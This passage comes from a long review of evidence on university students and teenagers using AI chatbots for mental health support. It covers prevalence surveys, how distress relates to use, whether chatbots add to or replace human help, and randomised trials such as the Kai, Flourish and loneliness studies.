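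Okechukwu and colleagues suggested that the way they asked the question might have lowered their estimate. Many surveys ask people what they use AI for. OxWell instead asked pupils where they had found mental health support, and listed platforms such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot beside options ranging from information websites to specialist services. A girl who had asked ChatGPT why her friends were ignoring her may not think of that as accessing mental health support, particularly when the same list includes specialist treatment. She would have been more likely to count it under the British Columbia survey's definition.

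Another result fits this explanation. Of the 662 pupils who reported using AI, 92.1 per cent had also used some other source of support, and only 52 had used AI alone. The 92.1 per cent figure would be too high if pupils who already saw themselves as seeking support were the most likely to recognise a chatbot conversation as support, because the question would then have missed pupils who talked only to a chatbot. The figure may also accurately reflect how pupils look for help.

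Age must explain some of the gap with Bath, because the pupils' mean age was 14 and more than half were in the first three years of secondary school. But it cannot explain all of it. Pupils aged about 16 to 18 made up 19.6 per cent of the sample, or roughly 4,700 people. Even if all 662 users had been in that group, which is very unlikely, the group's rate would have been 14 per cent.

The first American survey offers a comparison from almost the same months, and its results make it possible to work out a rate for under-18s. People aged 18 to 21 made up 37 per cent of the weighted sample, so:

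13.1 = (0.37 × 22.2) + (0.63 × rate among those aged 12 to 17)

The rate among the younger group comes to about 7.8 per cent, nearly three times the English figure. The countries differ, and the American question had no time limit, though few people can have used these tools for long by early 2025. The question's plain wording probably explains much of the difference. McBain and colleagues wanted 12-year-olds to understand it, so they asked about advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous, which covers everyday moods as well as illness.

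Wording does not explain everything, however. The Youth Endowment Fund put the rate at 25 per cent among teenagers in England and Wales, also over the past year. Its question also seems to have begun with support, since 53 per cent reported using some form of online mental health support, and AI chatbots were one form. Its respondents were 13 to 17, older on average than OxWell's, but a ninefold gap is too large for age alone to explain. Listing chatbots with other online help may have made them seem an ordinary choice, whereas OxWell's longer list included doctors and other professionals. The two organisations may also have reached very different teenagers. Only a direct test could show which of these matters most, with researchers giving two versions of the question to random halves of the same sample.

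Researchers carried out the school survey earlier than Bath's and with younger people. Its figure of 2.7 per cent also probably leaves out a lot of informal use that Bath's figure includes, so it is not a more cautious estimate of the same behaviour.

### Counting everyone, or only AI users

Whether a percentage is of AI users or of everyone matters much more for adults in general than for students. In Ofcom's survey, 54 per cent of UK adults used AI tools, and 12 per cent of those users said they used them for conversation, which works out at about 6.5 per cent of all adults. Users aged 25 to 34 were the most likely to use AI for conversation, at 19 per cent.

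Conversation differs from mental health support because it includes idle chat and may leave out someone who asks a chatbot one factual question about antidepressants. Ofcom also interviews about 20 people at length every year, and some of them had asked AI for advice about a break-up or used it for company when working from home. Asking for advice about a break-up would probably count as support in the Bath survey, but using AI for company might not.

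The charity Mental Health UK reported a much higher figure, 37 per cent, in *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*. It polled 2,000 people aged 16 and over between 27 October and 7 November 2025, while Ofcom's fieldwork was under way. If the result means 37 per cent of all adults, and if Ofcom was right that 54 per cent used AI at all, then more than two thirds of AI users had used it for their mental health. That is hard to reconcile with the 12 per cent who used it for conversation, even allowing for the different questions. If it means 37 per cent of AI users, the share of all adults would be about 20 per cent, which is still three times Ofcom's figure.

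Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) give the details of that poll in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, a review in which they tried to combine the results of 19 published surveys and other sources. They estimate that about 27 per cent of AI users have used AI for mental health support. This supports Bath's one in four less than the similar figures suggest. They treat the survey results as shares of AI users, but they include the first American survey's 13.1 per cent, which is a share of all respondents, whether or not they used AI, so it is unclear which population the average describes. The review also lists few surveys of university students, and the average for those is only 12.3 per cent. They include surveys that found 5 per cent among 428 students at an American university in 2024 and 19.9 per cent among 176 nursing students in Jordan.

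Surveys disagree widely, but the often repeated range of 3 to 70 per cent, which also comes from Bodner and colleagues, overstates the disagreement. For the low end they cite the AI company Anthropic, which analysed about 4.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude and classed 2.9 per cent as emotional or supportive. Because this is a share of conversations rather than people, someone who asks Claude for help with work every day and for comfort once a month would add little to it, but would still count as a user in a survey like Bath's. The high end appears to come from a Common Sense Media survey of American teenagers, for which the review's own table gives only 12 per cent for emotional or mental health support.

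In the review, the average was 35.8 per cent across 14 online polls that did not verify respondents' identity, or did not say whether they had, and 19 per cent across five that did. Automated programs can fill in open online surveys for the reward, and people who spend a lot of time on paid survey sites may use AI more than others. Five surveys are too few to prove that verification made the difference, and one of them had a result of 47 per cent, while the other four averaged 12 per cent. The Bath survey went to a known list of students, so fake respondents are less of a concern there than in an open online poll.

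### Is use growing?

The best evidence of growth comes from the two American surveys, in which the share of 12-to-21-year-olds who had asked AI for mental health advice rose from 13.1 to 19.2 per cent. McBain and colleagues described this as an increase over one year and dated the earlier survey to 2024, but the original paper dates it to February to March 2025, so the interval was eight or nine months. The rise of 6.1 points has a margin of error of a little under four points, by a rough calculation that allows for the weighting by age, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

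However, two differences between the surveys could each have produced part of the rise. The follow-up added "stressed" to the list of feelings, and many young people would admit to stress more readily than to sadness or anger. It also used one panel instead of two.

Nearly all the increase was among under-18s. The same calculation as before gives a rate of about 16 per cent for ages 12 to 17 in November, double the 7.8 per cent of the spring. At ages 18 to 21, the rise from 22.2 to 24.1 per cent is well within the margin of error. Use may also have grown among people of student age, but these surveys are too small to detect it.

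Regular use did not rise. In the first survey, 65.5 per cent of users sought advice at least monthly, compared with 42.8 per cent in the second. As a share of all young people, these users made up 8.6 per cent in the spring and 8.2 per cent in the autumn. The growth came from people who sought advice less than once a month. Asking whether people have ever used AI for advice tends to produce this pattern, because anyone who has tried it once will keep answering yes, so the total can rise even when the number using it each month stays the same. Bath's six-month question is less prone to this, and it will measure change better if the university repeats it with the same wording.

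No British survey yet shows how students' use of AI for mental health support is changing over time. HEPI first included options on wellbeing in 2026, so its next survey will be the first to allow a comparison. Over the three years of HEPI's series, the share of students who use AI for anything rose from 66 to 92 to 95 per cent, so any future increase in support-seeking will have to come mainly from students who already use AI for their work.

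Chatbot use is also common outside universities. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published the day after the Bath announcement, put chatbot use among adults at about two thirds. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the exact figures as 64 per cent of adults and 81 per cent of 11-to-17-year-olds in the last six months. The adult figure was 54 per cent the previous autumn, but the question then was about AI tools in general, so the two figures do not measure exactly the same thing. Among chatbot users aged 8 to 17, 9 per cent had used one for company or to have someone to talk to. Many of the older children in that group will reach university in the next few years already used to asking a chatbot for help with homework and, in some cases, with how they feel.

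## Which students turn to AI, and why?

Bath students with very low wellbeing were more likely than others to have used AI for mental health support. Researchers in the United States have found a similar link between distress and AI use in several other groups, so it probably isn't unique to the Bath respondents. The reason for the link is much less clear.

### The link with distress

The study closest to Bath's comes from Cindy Liu of Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, and her colleagues. They used the Healthy Minds Study, an annual web survey of American college students' mental health, and analysed the 2024–25 answers of 675 students at two institutions, which Fordham University described as an art and design school and a large public university. Eighteen per cent of the students, or about 120, had used AI for their mental health. According to Mass General Brigham, students with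 moderate depression, severe depression, severe anxiety or suicidality were each roughly twice as likely to have done so. These estimates can't be much more precise, because dividing about 120 users by symptom leaves small groups.

Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 from a commercial online panel in October 2025 for *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*. The invitation described a survey about seeking help for mental health and did not mention AI, so AI users had no special reason to take part. Even so, 35.3 per cent said they used AI for their mental health on at least one day in a typical week. That is well above Bath's figure, even though Bath counted anyone who had done so once in six months. The researchers warned against treating this as a national figure. People who join paid survey panels may be unusually comfortable with technology, and 70 per cent of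 this sample had seen a mental health professional at some point.

Respondents whose answers to a four-question screening test suggested moderate to severe depression or anxiety were more likely to use AI than other respondents (adjusted odds ratio 1.71, 95 per cent interval 1.36 to 2.15). Given the overall level of use in the survey, that corresponds to roughly 43 per cent of people with symptoms and 31 per cent of people without.

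After allowing for symptoms and other traits, the researchers found that people who had thought about killing themselves in the past year were no more likely than others to use AI (odds ratio 1.03), but were more likely to use it heavily (odds ratio 2.42). The researchers defined heavy use by a combination of frequency and time, such as an hour or more a day on three or four days a week. Only 99 people met this definition, so the interval around 2.42 is wide, from 1.49 to 3.95, but the link held under other definitions of heavy use.

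Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, described a study of adults who already used generative AI. Nearly a third had used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among those with severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. Because the study compared only existing users, it partly addresses the possibility that distressed people are simply more likely to use AI for everything.

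The pattern also appears at younger ages. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* that use in the English school survey was markedly higher among marginalised and vulnerable young people.

The largest study, of nearly 100,000 young adults, provides the least direct evidence because it covered people who asked AI about their health in general, not specifically about mental health. Yusen Zhai of the University of Florida led the analysis. The university's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* reports that these people had 52 per cent greater odds of screening positive for anxiety and 46 per cent greater odds for depression, after adjusting for age, ethnicity, sex, socioeconomic status and other factors.

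About 52 per cent of the people who asked AI about health screened positive for anxiety, compared with 43 per cent of those who did not. For depression, the figures were 47 and 38 per cent. The data are from 2023 and 2024, when far fewer people used chatbots and the early users may have been unusual.

### Who else uses it more

Findings on other traits are less consistent. In the follow-up survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, McBain and colleagues found that girls and women had about twice the odds of using AI for mental health advice (2.10). Ueda and colleagues found no difference between men and women. The sex difference may fade with age or depend on the wording of the question.

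AI use varied by ethnicity in both American adult samples, but the groups with higher use differed. In Liu's study, Asian students had about twice the odds of use. In Ueda's study, the odds were about twice as high for black respondents as for white respondents, and 1.4 times as high for Hispanic respondents. Ueda and colleagues suggested that stigma, limited access to care and mistrust of services might make AI more appealing to minority groups, but they did not test these reasons. The results are also a poor guide to Bath because the American and British health systems are so different.

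Being young does not seem essential either. In Ueda's sample, people in their thirties had higher odds of using AI for their mental health than people aged 18 to 29. The habit may be common among working adults too, though student surveys can make it look specific to students.

Fordham reported that, in Liu's study, using AI for other things, such as schoolwork or planning a trip, was one of the strongest predictors of using it for mental health support. A student who already has ChatGPT open for an essay can easily ask it about something else.

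### Why distress and AI use go together

Distress almost certainly leads some students to AI. Part of the link between distress and using AI for mental health support is almost automatic, because people with no worries have little reason to seek such support. Ueda and colleagues gave this as the likely reason for their result. It explains the Florida result less well, since both healthy and unhealthy people have ordinary medical questions, though anxious people may also worry more about physical symptoms.

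It is also possible that using AI makes some people more distressed. Zhai described how this could happen:

- a person feels uncertain about a symptom and asks a chatbot for reassurance
- the chatbot gives a confident answer, which brings some relief
- the answer raises a new doubt, so the person asks again

Repeatedly asking a chatbot questions could feed rumination or health anxiety. A search engine mostly supplies links, whereas a chatbot replies directly to each follow-up question, so another answer is always available. This mechanism is plausible, but Zhai offered it only as a possibility, and it cannot be tested with the Florida data.

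The odds ratios do not show which of these explanations is right. Before any adjustment, the odds ratio for anxiety among AI users is the same as the odds ratio for AI use among anxious people. The same table can therefore support a headline that AI users are more anxious or one that anxious people use AI more.

A shared cause could produce the link even if neither distress nor AI use had any effect on the other. Take an invented university of 1,000 students, of whom 300 are lonely. Among the lonely students, 40 per cent have low wellbeing and 40 per cent use AI for support. Among the other 700, 10 per cent have low wellbeing and 20 per cent use AI. Suppose that within each group, students with low wellbeing are no more likely than anyone else to use AI. The totals are then:

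- low wellbeing: 190 students, of whom 62 use AI (33 per cent)
- other students: 810, of whom 198 use AI (24 per cent)
- odds ratio: about 1.5

Loneliness alone would have produced a gap about as large as the smallest one consistent with Bath's published results.

The evidence on whether loneliness plays this part is mixed. In the Cibyl study, AI use was highest among people with low mental health, no friends or poor-quality friendships, according to Wonkhe. Ueda and colleagues asked how many friends people could confide in, and those with none were slightly less likely to use AI, although the difference could be due to chance. These results can be partly reconciled, because someone can have a confidant and still feel lonely, and because Ueda and colleagues controlled for depression and anxiety. If loneliness leads to AI use mainly by making people depressed, that adjustment would hide much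 of its effect.

Lai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Depression and the use of conversational AI for companionship among college students*, examined loneliness as the step between depression and AI companionship. Their survey was cross-sectional, so they had to assume the order in which these developed. A student might become depressed, then lonely, then talk to a chatbot, or might talk to a chatbot so much that they see less of their friends.

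Poor access to care may also explain why some students turn to AI. Liu and colleagues noted that formal care may feel inaccessible to students with severe depression and to Asian students, and both groups used AI more. But people in Ueda's sample who were currently seeing a professional had about twice the odds of using AI of people who had never seen one. A simple lack of access cannot explain that, although people with fortnightly appointments still have no access to a counsellor between them.

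Heavy general use of AI probably accounts for some of the link too. The medical publisher HMP Global Learning Network reported a study of US adults in which frequent users of AI for any purpose had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms. If people with depressive symptoms use AI more in general, some of them will ask it about their mood. This association is weaker than the ones for mental health use, so general use is unlikely to explain the whole link. Frequent users will also include some people who were seeking support in the first place.

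### How researchers could find out

Researchers could give the same students a short questionnaire every week for a term to see whether their mood dropped before or after they started asking AI for support. They could also compare each student's good and bad weeks. This would remove the influence of stable traits, such as a general liking for technology, but not of temporary circumstances, such as an exam period that could both lower students' mood and keep them using a chatbot all day.

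A randomised trial could test whether AI worsens distress, and random allocation could also test whether poor access to support leads students to use AI. For example, a university with too few early counselling appointments could allocate them by lottery. If long waits lead students to use AI, those who won an early appointment should use it less than those who did not. A lottery for places in a buddy scheme would similarly test the role of loneliness.

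The Bath team's planned study of several universities could help show whether distress comes before or after AI use, if it follows the same students over time. Until someone does such a study, the safest reading is that distress leads to AI use in many cases. It is also reasonable to suspect that ordinary use causes harm, but there is little direct evidence that it does.

### The reasons students give

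Students' own accounts describe what they think they are getting from AI, but can't establish cause and effect across a whole population. In the Cibyl study, 33 per cent of students and recent graduates used an AI tool to help manage their mental health, while 18 per cent named a chatbot as somewhere they had turned when struggling. If both figures are shares of the whole sample, at least 15 per cent of respondents used AI for their mental health without counting it as somewhere they went for help. They may have seen it as more like a notebook or a search engine.

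The reported uses fit that idea. Among those using AI for their mental health, 22 per cent used it to get clarity, find solutions or plan how to deal with a difficult situation. Nineteen per cent vented worries and frustrations, 11 per cent wanted help with stress, anxiety or low mood, or coping strategies that a counsellor might teach, and 10 per cent wanted something that would respond to them. Smaller numbers tracked their moods or kept a kind of journal. Nine respondents described using AI to get through an acute crisis.

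In their written answers, students said they used AI when they found it hard to talk or did not want to burden anyone. Many were apologetic about using it. A few had tried its advice and rejected it, and some objected to using AI at all on ethical or environmental grounds.

The 33 per cent figure comes from a sample in which only 64 per cent of respondents were in full-time study, down from 86 per cent a year earlier. Over the same year, the sample shifted towards graduates and older respondents. It also shrank, from over 12,000 in 2024 to 6,685 in 2025 and 4,637 in 2026. Ueda's result for people in their thirties suggests that an older sample would not use AI less.

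Bath students gave some of the same reasons several years earlier. Groot, Ainsworth and colleagues interviewed 21 of them in April and May 2023 for *Understanding University Students’ Experiences of Engaging With AI and Apps*. The researchers advertised mainly to psychology and computer science students, and excluded anyone who was receiving treatment for a mental health condition or who scored above a cut-off for depression or anxiety. The interviewees were therefore in reasonably good mental health, unlike the group with the highest use in the Bath survey.

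Most students saw no reason to use such tools while they felt well. If they wanted to feel better, they would go for a run or play squash, which also meant seeing people. They would consider an app or AI when their usual methods stopped working. One student relied on friends for support but could imagine using an app if the problem was with those friends. Another would stop after a few sessions, once things had improved, and return if they got worse. These accounts roughly fit the idea that distress leads to use, although another student said that a self-help exercise might feel out of reach just when he was stressed.

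The students interviewed were also drawn to AI because it isn't a person. They worried that friends, family or therapists would judge them, and some felt guilty about taking up a GP's time when they knew services had long waiting lists.

Stigma both drew students to apps and put them off. Students thought they could hide their use of an app more easily than a visit to a counsellor, but one pointed out that someone might see a mental health app on their phone and wonder what was wrong with them. Another thought there might be more stigma in using the university's own app than a commercial one such as Headspace. A general-purpose chatbot avoids both problems because nobody draws conclusions from seeing ChatGPT on a student's phone. This may be part of why students take personal questions to it instead of to a product designed for them.

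The study is limited as evidence about AI. Students shifted between talking about AI and about apps in general, including mood trackers and meditation apps, and some spoke hypothetically about tools they had never used. The interviewer had planned to ask about promoting wellbeing, so the remarks about support in a crisis did not come from systematic questions. ChatGPT was also only a few months old in spring 2023. Many of the students doubted its competence, and those doubts may have weakened since, but a fear of judgement has little to do with how good the software is.

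A larger American study tested which beliefs are associated with wanting to use AI. In *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?*, Park, Brown and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,155 students at a university in the south-eastern United States and 651 adults from an online panel. They used the Health Belief Model, which holds that people decide whether to seek help by weighing the benefits they expect against the barriers they see. Participants rated AI and human therapists on the same 12 points, such as emotional support, privacy and cost, and then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they intended to use each regularly.

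Participants rated therapists higher for emotional support, coping skills and personal advice, and AI higher for availability and affordability. Intention to use AI was higher among students who believed it could support them emotionally, help with relationships and tailor its answers to them, and lower among those who doubted its reliability. For each of these beliefs, a typical difference in rating (one standard deviation) went with a difference of about five points in intention. The students who thought AI was especially available were not the ones who most intended to use it.

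If nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot is cheap and always available, that belief cannot explain why one student wants to use it and another doesn't. It may still be why students consider a chatbot in the first place, as the accounts of not wanting to trouble a friend or a GP suggest.

### Does AI add to human help or replace it?

Most people who use AI for support also seem to get help from other people. Cibyl's respondents often said they used AI alongside other support, as did the great majority of AI users in the English school survey. McBain and colleagues found that young people who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the past six months had 1.89 times the odds of using AI for advice. *Use of AI for Health Purposes and Its Association with Anxiety*, an analysis of earlier Healthy Minds data, found that more anxious students were more likely both to ask AI about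 health and to use professional mental health services.

These results are weaker evidence against AI replacing professional help than they seem. People in distress tend to look for help in several places at once, so AI users could see professionals more often than non-users even if each AI user had cut back on appointments since starting to use chatbots.

Researchers at Rutgers and Harvard surveyed 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24 and found that 34.1 per cent had used a generative AI chatbot for mental health support (Wong, 2026, *More than 1 in 3 US young adults report using generative AI*). Most of these users, 27 per cent of the whole sample, had done so in the past month. People who used AI were more likely than others to talk to friends and family, but no more likely to get professional help.

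The result for friends and family counts against the fear that chatbots are generally replacing conversation with other people. The result for professional help is harder to interpret. If the AI users were more distressed than other people, as in the other studies, they would be expected to see professionals more often. Perhaps AI replaced some appointments, or perhaps they turned to AI because they could not find or afford a professional.

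Ueda and colleagues asked 511 people who used AI for their mental health and had seen a professional at some time whether they now saw professionals less often, about as often or more often than before they started using AI.

| AI users | Number | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All who had ever seen a professional | 511 | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |
| Seeing one now | 172 | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
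| Had seen one only in the past | 339 | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Heavy AI users | 83 | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| Other AI users | 428 | 24.1% | 61.2% | 14.7% |

Twice as many people said they saw a professional less often after starting to use AI as said they did so more often, but this may not mean that AI replaced counselling. Of the 145 who reported a fall, 118 were no longer seeing a professional at all, and some may have stopped because they recovered, moved house, ran out of money or reached the end of a fixed course. Among people still in counselling, more reported a rise than a fall, but that group excludes anyone who gave up counselling because of AI, so it understates any replacement.

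Park and colleagues concluded that students treat AI and therapy as complements, while adults in general are more likely to treat them as substitutes. They suggested that students can combine the two because they have support on campus. About 10 per cent of the students thought AI could act as a substitute therapist, compared with 30 per cent of the adults, which fits the conclusion. But some other results for students look more like substitution. Students who doubted that therapists were reliable were more inclined to use AI, and those who worried about privacy with AI were more inclined to see a therapist.

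The study also measured what students intended to do, with one question for each kind of help, rather than what they later did. A student may intend to see a counsellor and use a chatbot between sessions, then find that the counsellor has no appointments. Among the American students, the belief most strongly tied to wanting therapy was that it was affordable. Cost should matter less at a British university with free counselling, where waiting is the more likely obstacle.

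There is better evidence about what people would prefer. In the Cibyl study, 60 per cent preferred in-person counselling and 19 per cent preferred it online. This suggests that many students value being in a room with someone, but it does not show that they prefer counsellors to AI, because the question compared two ways of seeing a human counsellor. Ueda and colleagues did compare professionals with AI, and their respondents rated seeking help from a professional 1.7 points higher on a seven-point scale. When asked to choose up to three sources they usually turned to, about 60 per cent named family, 58 per cent friends and 19 per cent generative AI.

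Jim Dickinson concluded in the Wonkhe article that students use machines when people aren't there. That is a fair reading of the preferences, but it leaves out students who have people around them and choose not to tell them. In McBain's follow-up, 63.3 per cent of those who had asked AI for mental health advice had told nobody about it. For students who didn't want to burden a friend, AI replaced a conversation only if they would otherwise have had one. Some would eventually have rung the friend, but others would have said nothing to anyone, so for them the chatbot was an addition.

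AI is most plausibly replacing professional care among heavy users. Half of the heavy users in Ueda's survey who had ever seen a professional now did so less often, and only heavy users rated AI as highly as a human professional for a general mental health concern. They also had higher odds of suicidal thoughts. These findings come from fewer than 100 people, and some may have become heavy users because they lost access to care. Still, a university that wanted to know whether AI was displacing its counsellors would learn more by asking students how often they use AI and what they have stopped doing since they started than by counting everyone who has tried it.

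## Does AI support improve students' mental health?

The Bath survey cannot show whether AI helped the students who used it, because it measured use and not outcomes. To judge that, the researchers would need to know how those students felt before and after using AI, and how they would have felt without it.

Randomised trials by other researchers suggest that some purpose-built chatbots modestly reduce students' anxiety and depression compared with a waiting list. It is much less clear whether ChatGPT and the other general-purpose chatbots that students mostly use have the same effect.

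### Why users' own ratings are weak evidence

In the Mental Health UK poll, 66 per cent of people who had used chatbots for their mental health found them beneficial. People who say a conversation calmed them are probably right. But people tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many would feel better a few weeks later even without a chatbot.

Suppose 100 students start using a chatbot during a bad week, and 60 of them would recover within a month whatever they did. If the chatbot has no effect, those 60 still recover, and many of them will credit the chatbot. Students who dislike a tool also tend to stop using it. If 30 of the 40 who did not recover stopped using the chatbot, a survey of current users would find that 60 out of 70, or 86 per cent, had improved. Including former users would lower the figure to 60 per cent, but those recoveries could still be wrongly attributed to the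 chatbot.

A trial of the wellbeing app Flourish shows why a comparison group matters. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave some students the app and put others on a waiting list. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, probably because students were making friends, so anyone surveying only app users would have credited the app with the whole fall. Flourishing, a broad measure of meaning, relationships and self-acceptance, stayed level among app users but slipped slightly among the other students. Without the second group, the app would have seemed to have no effect on it.

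Studies without a comparison group can report very large improvements. Researchers usually give the size of an effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review, describes an uncontrolled study in which depression fell by 1.53 standard deviations after people used a mindfulness chatbot. In a randomised trial of another chatbot, Woebot's advantage over a self-help e-book was 0.44 standard deviations. The chatbots and the participants differed, so some of the gap may be real. But the larger figure also includes any natural recovery, which the comparison with the e-book group largely removes from the Woebot result.

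The same caution applies to a much-quoted result for Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College in the United States. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent among users with depression. That figure is how much these users improved, not how much more they improved than a comparison group on a waiting list. Therabot users did improve more than that group, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

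### Anxiety and depression

The most substantial student trial took place in Israel between April and October 2025. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to one of three groups for 12 weeks:

- 336 used Kai, a purpose-built chatbot that runs in ordinary messaging apps
- 331 went to face-to-face group therapy
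- 328 joined a waiting list

Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, adds that the students had mild to moderate distress. Kai offers daily check-ins, a journal, and short exercises drawn from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) and similar treatments. The researchers encouraged students to use it at least three times a week. Licensed psychologists led the therapy groups, which met weekly for 90 minutes.

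The table compares the scores of students in the Kai group with those of the other students. The three-month results come from ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026).

| Outcome | Kai against waiting list, at 12 weeks | Kai against waiting list, three months later | Kai against group therapy, at 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (scale of 0 to 21) | 2.15 points lower | 2.08 points lower | 2.17 points lower |
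| Depression (0 to 27) | 1.99 points lower | 1.79 points lower | no clear difference |
| Wellbeing (0 to 100) | 9.16 points higher | 10.13 points higher | 5.72 points higher |
| Post-traumatic stress | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |

The differences in anxiety are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are modest. The anxiety questionnaire asks how often a person has had each of seven symptoms, such as trouble relaxing. A student would score two points lower if two of these symptoms went from "more than half the days" to "several days". Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told The Washington Times (2026) it was not clear that people actually felt less depressed or anxious.

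HCPLive, a medical news site, reported that 57.9 per cent of Kai users who started with clinical levels of anxiety fell below the threshold, compared with 14.4 per cent in group therapy and 9.8 per cent on the waiting list. A student who drops from just above the threshold to just below it counts the same as one who loses nearly every symptom, and in a sample with mild to moderate distress, many probably started close to the threshold. Even so, the wide gap suggests that students with clinical anxiety improved by more than the two-point average.

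Kai outperformed group therapy, but the therapy groups in this trial reduced anxiety no more than the waiting list did. This result doesn't show whether Kai would do better than a university's own counsellors, who usually see students one at a time.

About 35 per cent of each group had dropped out by the three-month follow-up, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*. Even with equal dropout rates, the results could be biased if students left each group for different reasons. If Kai users left because the chatbot wasn't helping, while students on the waiting list left because they had recovered, the results from the remaining students would overstate Kai's benefit. The researchers rightly kept everyone in their assigned group, but any analysis still has to make assumptions about missing answers.

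Students also knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. Those who had used the chatbot for 12 weeks may have expected to feel better than those still waiting for it, which could have affected their ratings. The lead author, Anat Shoshani, is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot. A large randomised trial is still useful evidence, but a repeat by researchers with no stake in the product would add a lot to it.

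Dolan also reported that Kai users in the trial became less likely to say they intended to seek therapy. Some may have felt well enough not to need it, while others may have put off professional help that would have done them more good. The students' symptom scores are not enough to tell these two groups apart.

Other trials found effects in the same direction, but they add less certainty than their number suggests. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, searched for every randomised trial with university students up to August 2026, but few reported results that could be combined. Compared with a waiting list or a similarly undemanding alternative, chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 standard deviations across three trials and anxiety by 0.44 across four. If scores follow a bell curve,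 an effect of 0.41 means that about 66 per cent of chatbot users end up less depressed than the average student in the comparison group, compared with 50 per cent if the chatbot had no effect.

The Kai trial is among both the three trials and the four trials behind these averages, so they do not independently confirm its result. Shao and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as low, partly because so many students dropped out. One of the anxiety trials counted only students who stayed to the end. Kuta and colleagues (2026) tested an AI therapy chatbot and found somewhat better depression and anxiety scores among its users, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

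A chatbot's measured benefit also depends on what it is compared with. Two of the trials in the review compared MYLO, a scripted chatbot that helps people think through a problem, with a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns a user's statements back into questions. MYLO did no better. For depression, the average difference was 0.17 standard deviations in ELIZA's favour, with an interval from 0.58 in favour of MYLO to 0.91 in favour of ELIZA. Two small trials of a pre-generative chatbot are limited evidence, but they leave open the possibility that a good part of the benefit comes from putting a problem into words, or from the hope and novelty of trying something, rather than from the therapeutic content.

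### Wellbeing and loneliness

The Flourish trial focused more on keeping students well than on treating symptoms. It ran for six weeks in autumn 2024 with 486 undergraduates, most of them women, at three American institutions. The students received course or research credit for answering surveys. The researchers asked the app group to use Flourish at least two days a week. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, talks with students about how they feel and then suggests an activity, such as a breathing exercise or paying someone a compliment.

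By the sixth week, app users reported more positive feelings than the waiting-list group, by 0.33 standard deviations. They also did slightly better on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and flourishing. The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. The students were not a clinical group, and the researchers estimated that they used the app for only 5 to 20 minutes a week, so there may have been little room for symptoms to change.

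The individual positive results are fragile. The researchers tested about a dozen outcomes, so an app with no effect would still produce about one statistically significant result in every two trials. Flourish produced six, more than chance normally would, although the outcomes overlap and so tend to rise and fall together. None of the six would remain significant under the strictest common correction for running so many tests. The app probably helped students' general mood, but it is hard to be confident about its effect on any single outcome, such as mindfulness.

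Between 26 and 30 per cent of each group did not complete the final survey, and only 43 per cent of the app group reported using the app as often as asked throughout. Two of the authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it. Authors without these ties led recruitment and data collection. As in the Kai trial, the researchers compared the app with a waiting list, so they could not rule out that students responded to the attention rather than the app itself.

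*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), from the University of British Columbia (UBC), describes a more demanding comparison. UBC researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. One group texted another first-year student they did not know. Another chatted with Sam, a generative chatbot the researchers had designed to be an ideal supportive friend. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

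Only the students who texted each other became less lonely. Their loneliness scores fell by about 9 per cent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students who talked to Sam, a chatbot, felt less negative after a chat than the journal writers did after an entry, but they ended the two weeks as lonely as those who had written one journal sentence a day.

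The researchers found more expressions of empathy in Sam's messages than in those of the human partners, so a lack of warmth doesn't explain this. Students, though, showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggested that looking after someone else is part of what makes people feel they matter, and a chatbot gives them no chance to do it. A fellow student can also become a friend. Petrova (2026) reported in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of the students in the texting pairs exchanged contact details at the end.

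That article also mentions two limits. The pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, which may have given them an advantage over Sam. Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, so the result may not hold for someone with nobody to talk to. The experiment also doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier. Wonkhe called it the best trial to date on students and loneliness, which is a fair comparison, but the trial lasted only two weeks.

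The two trials' results on loneliness seem to conflict, since Flourish reduced it slightly and Sam did not. The difference in comparison groups could explain this, because it is easier to show a benefit over doing nothing than over keeping a journal. The design of the apps may also matter, since Sunnie repeatedly encouraged students to do things with other people, while Sam acted as a friend. If that is the reason, a chatbot reduces loneliness to the extent that it gets students to see other people.

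### What a small study can establish

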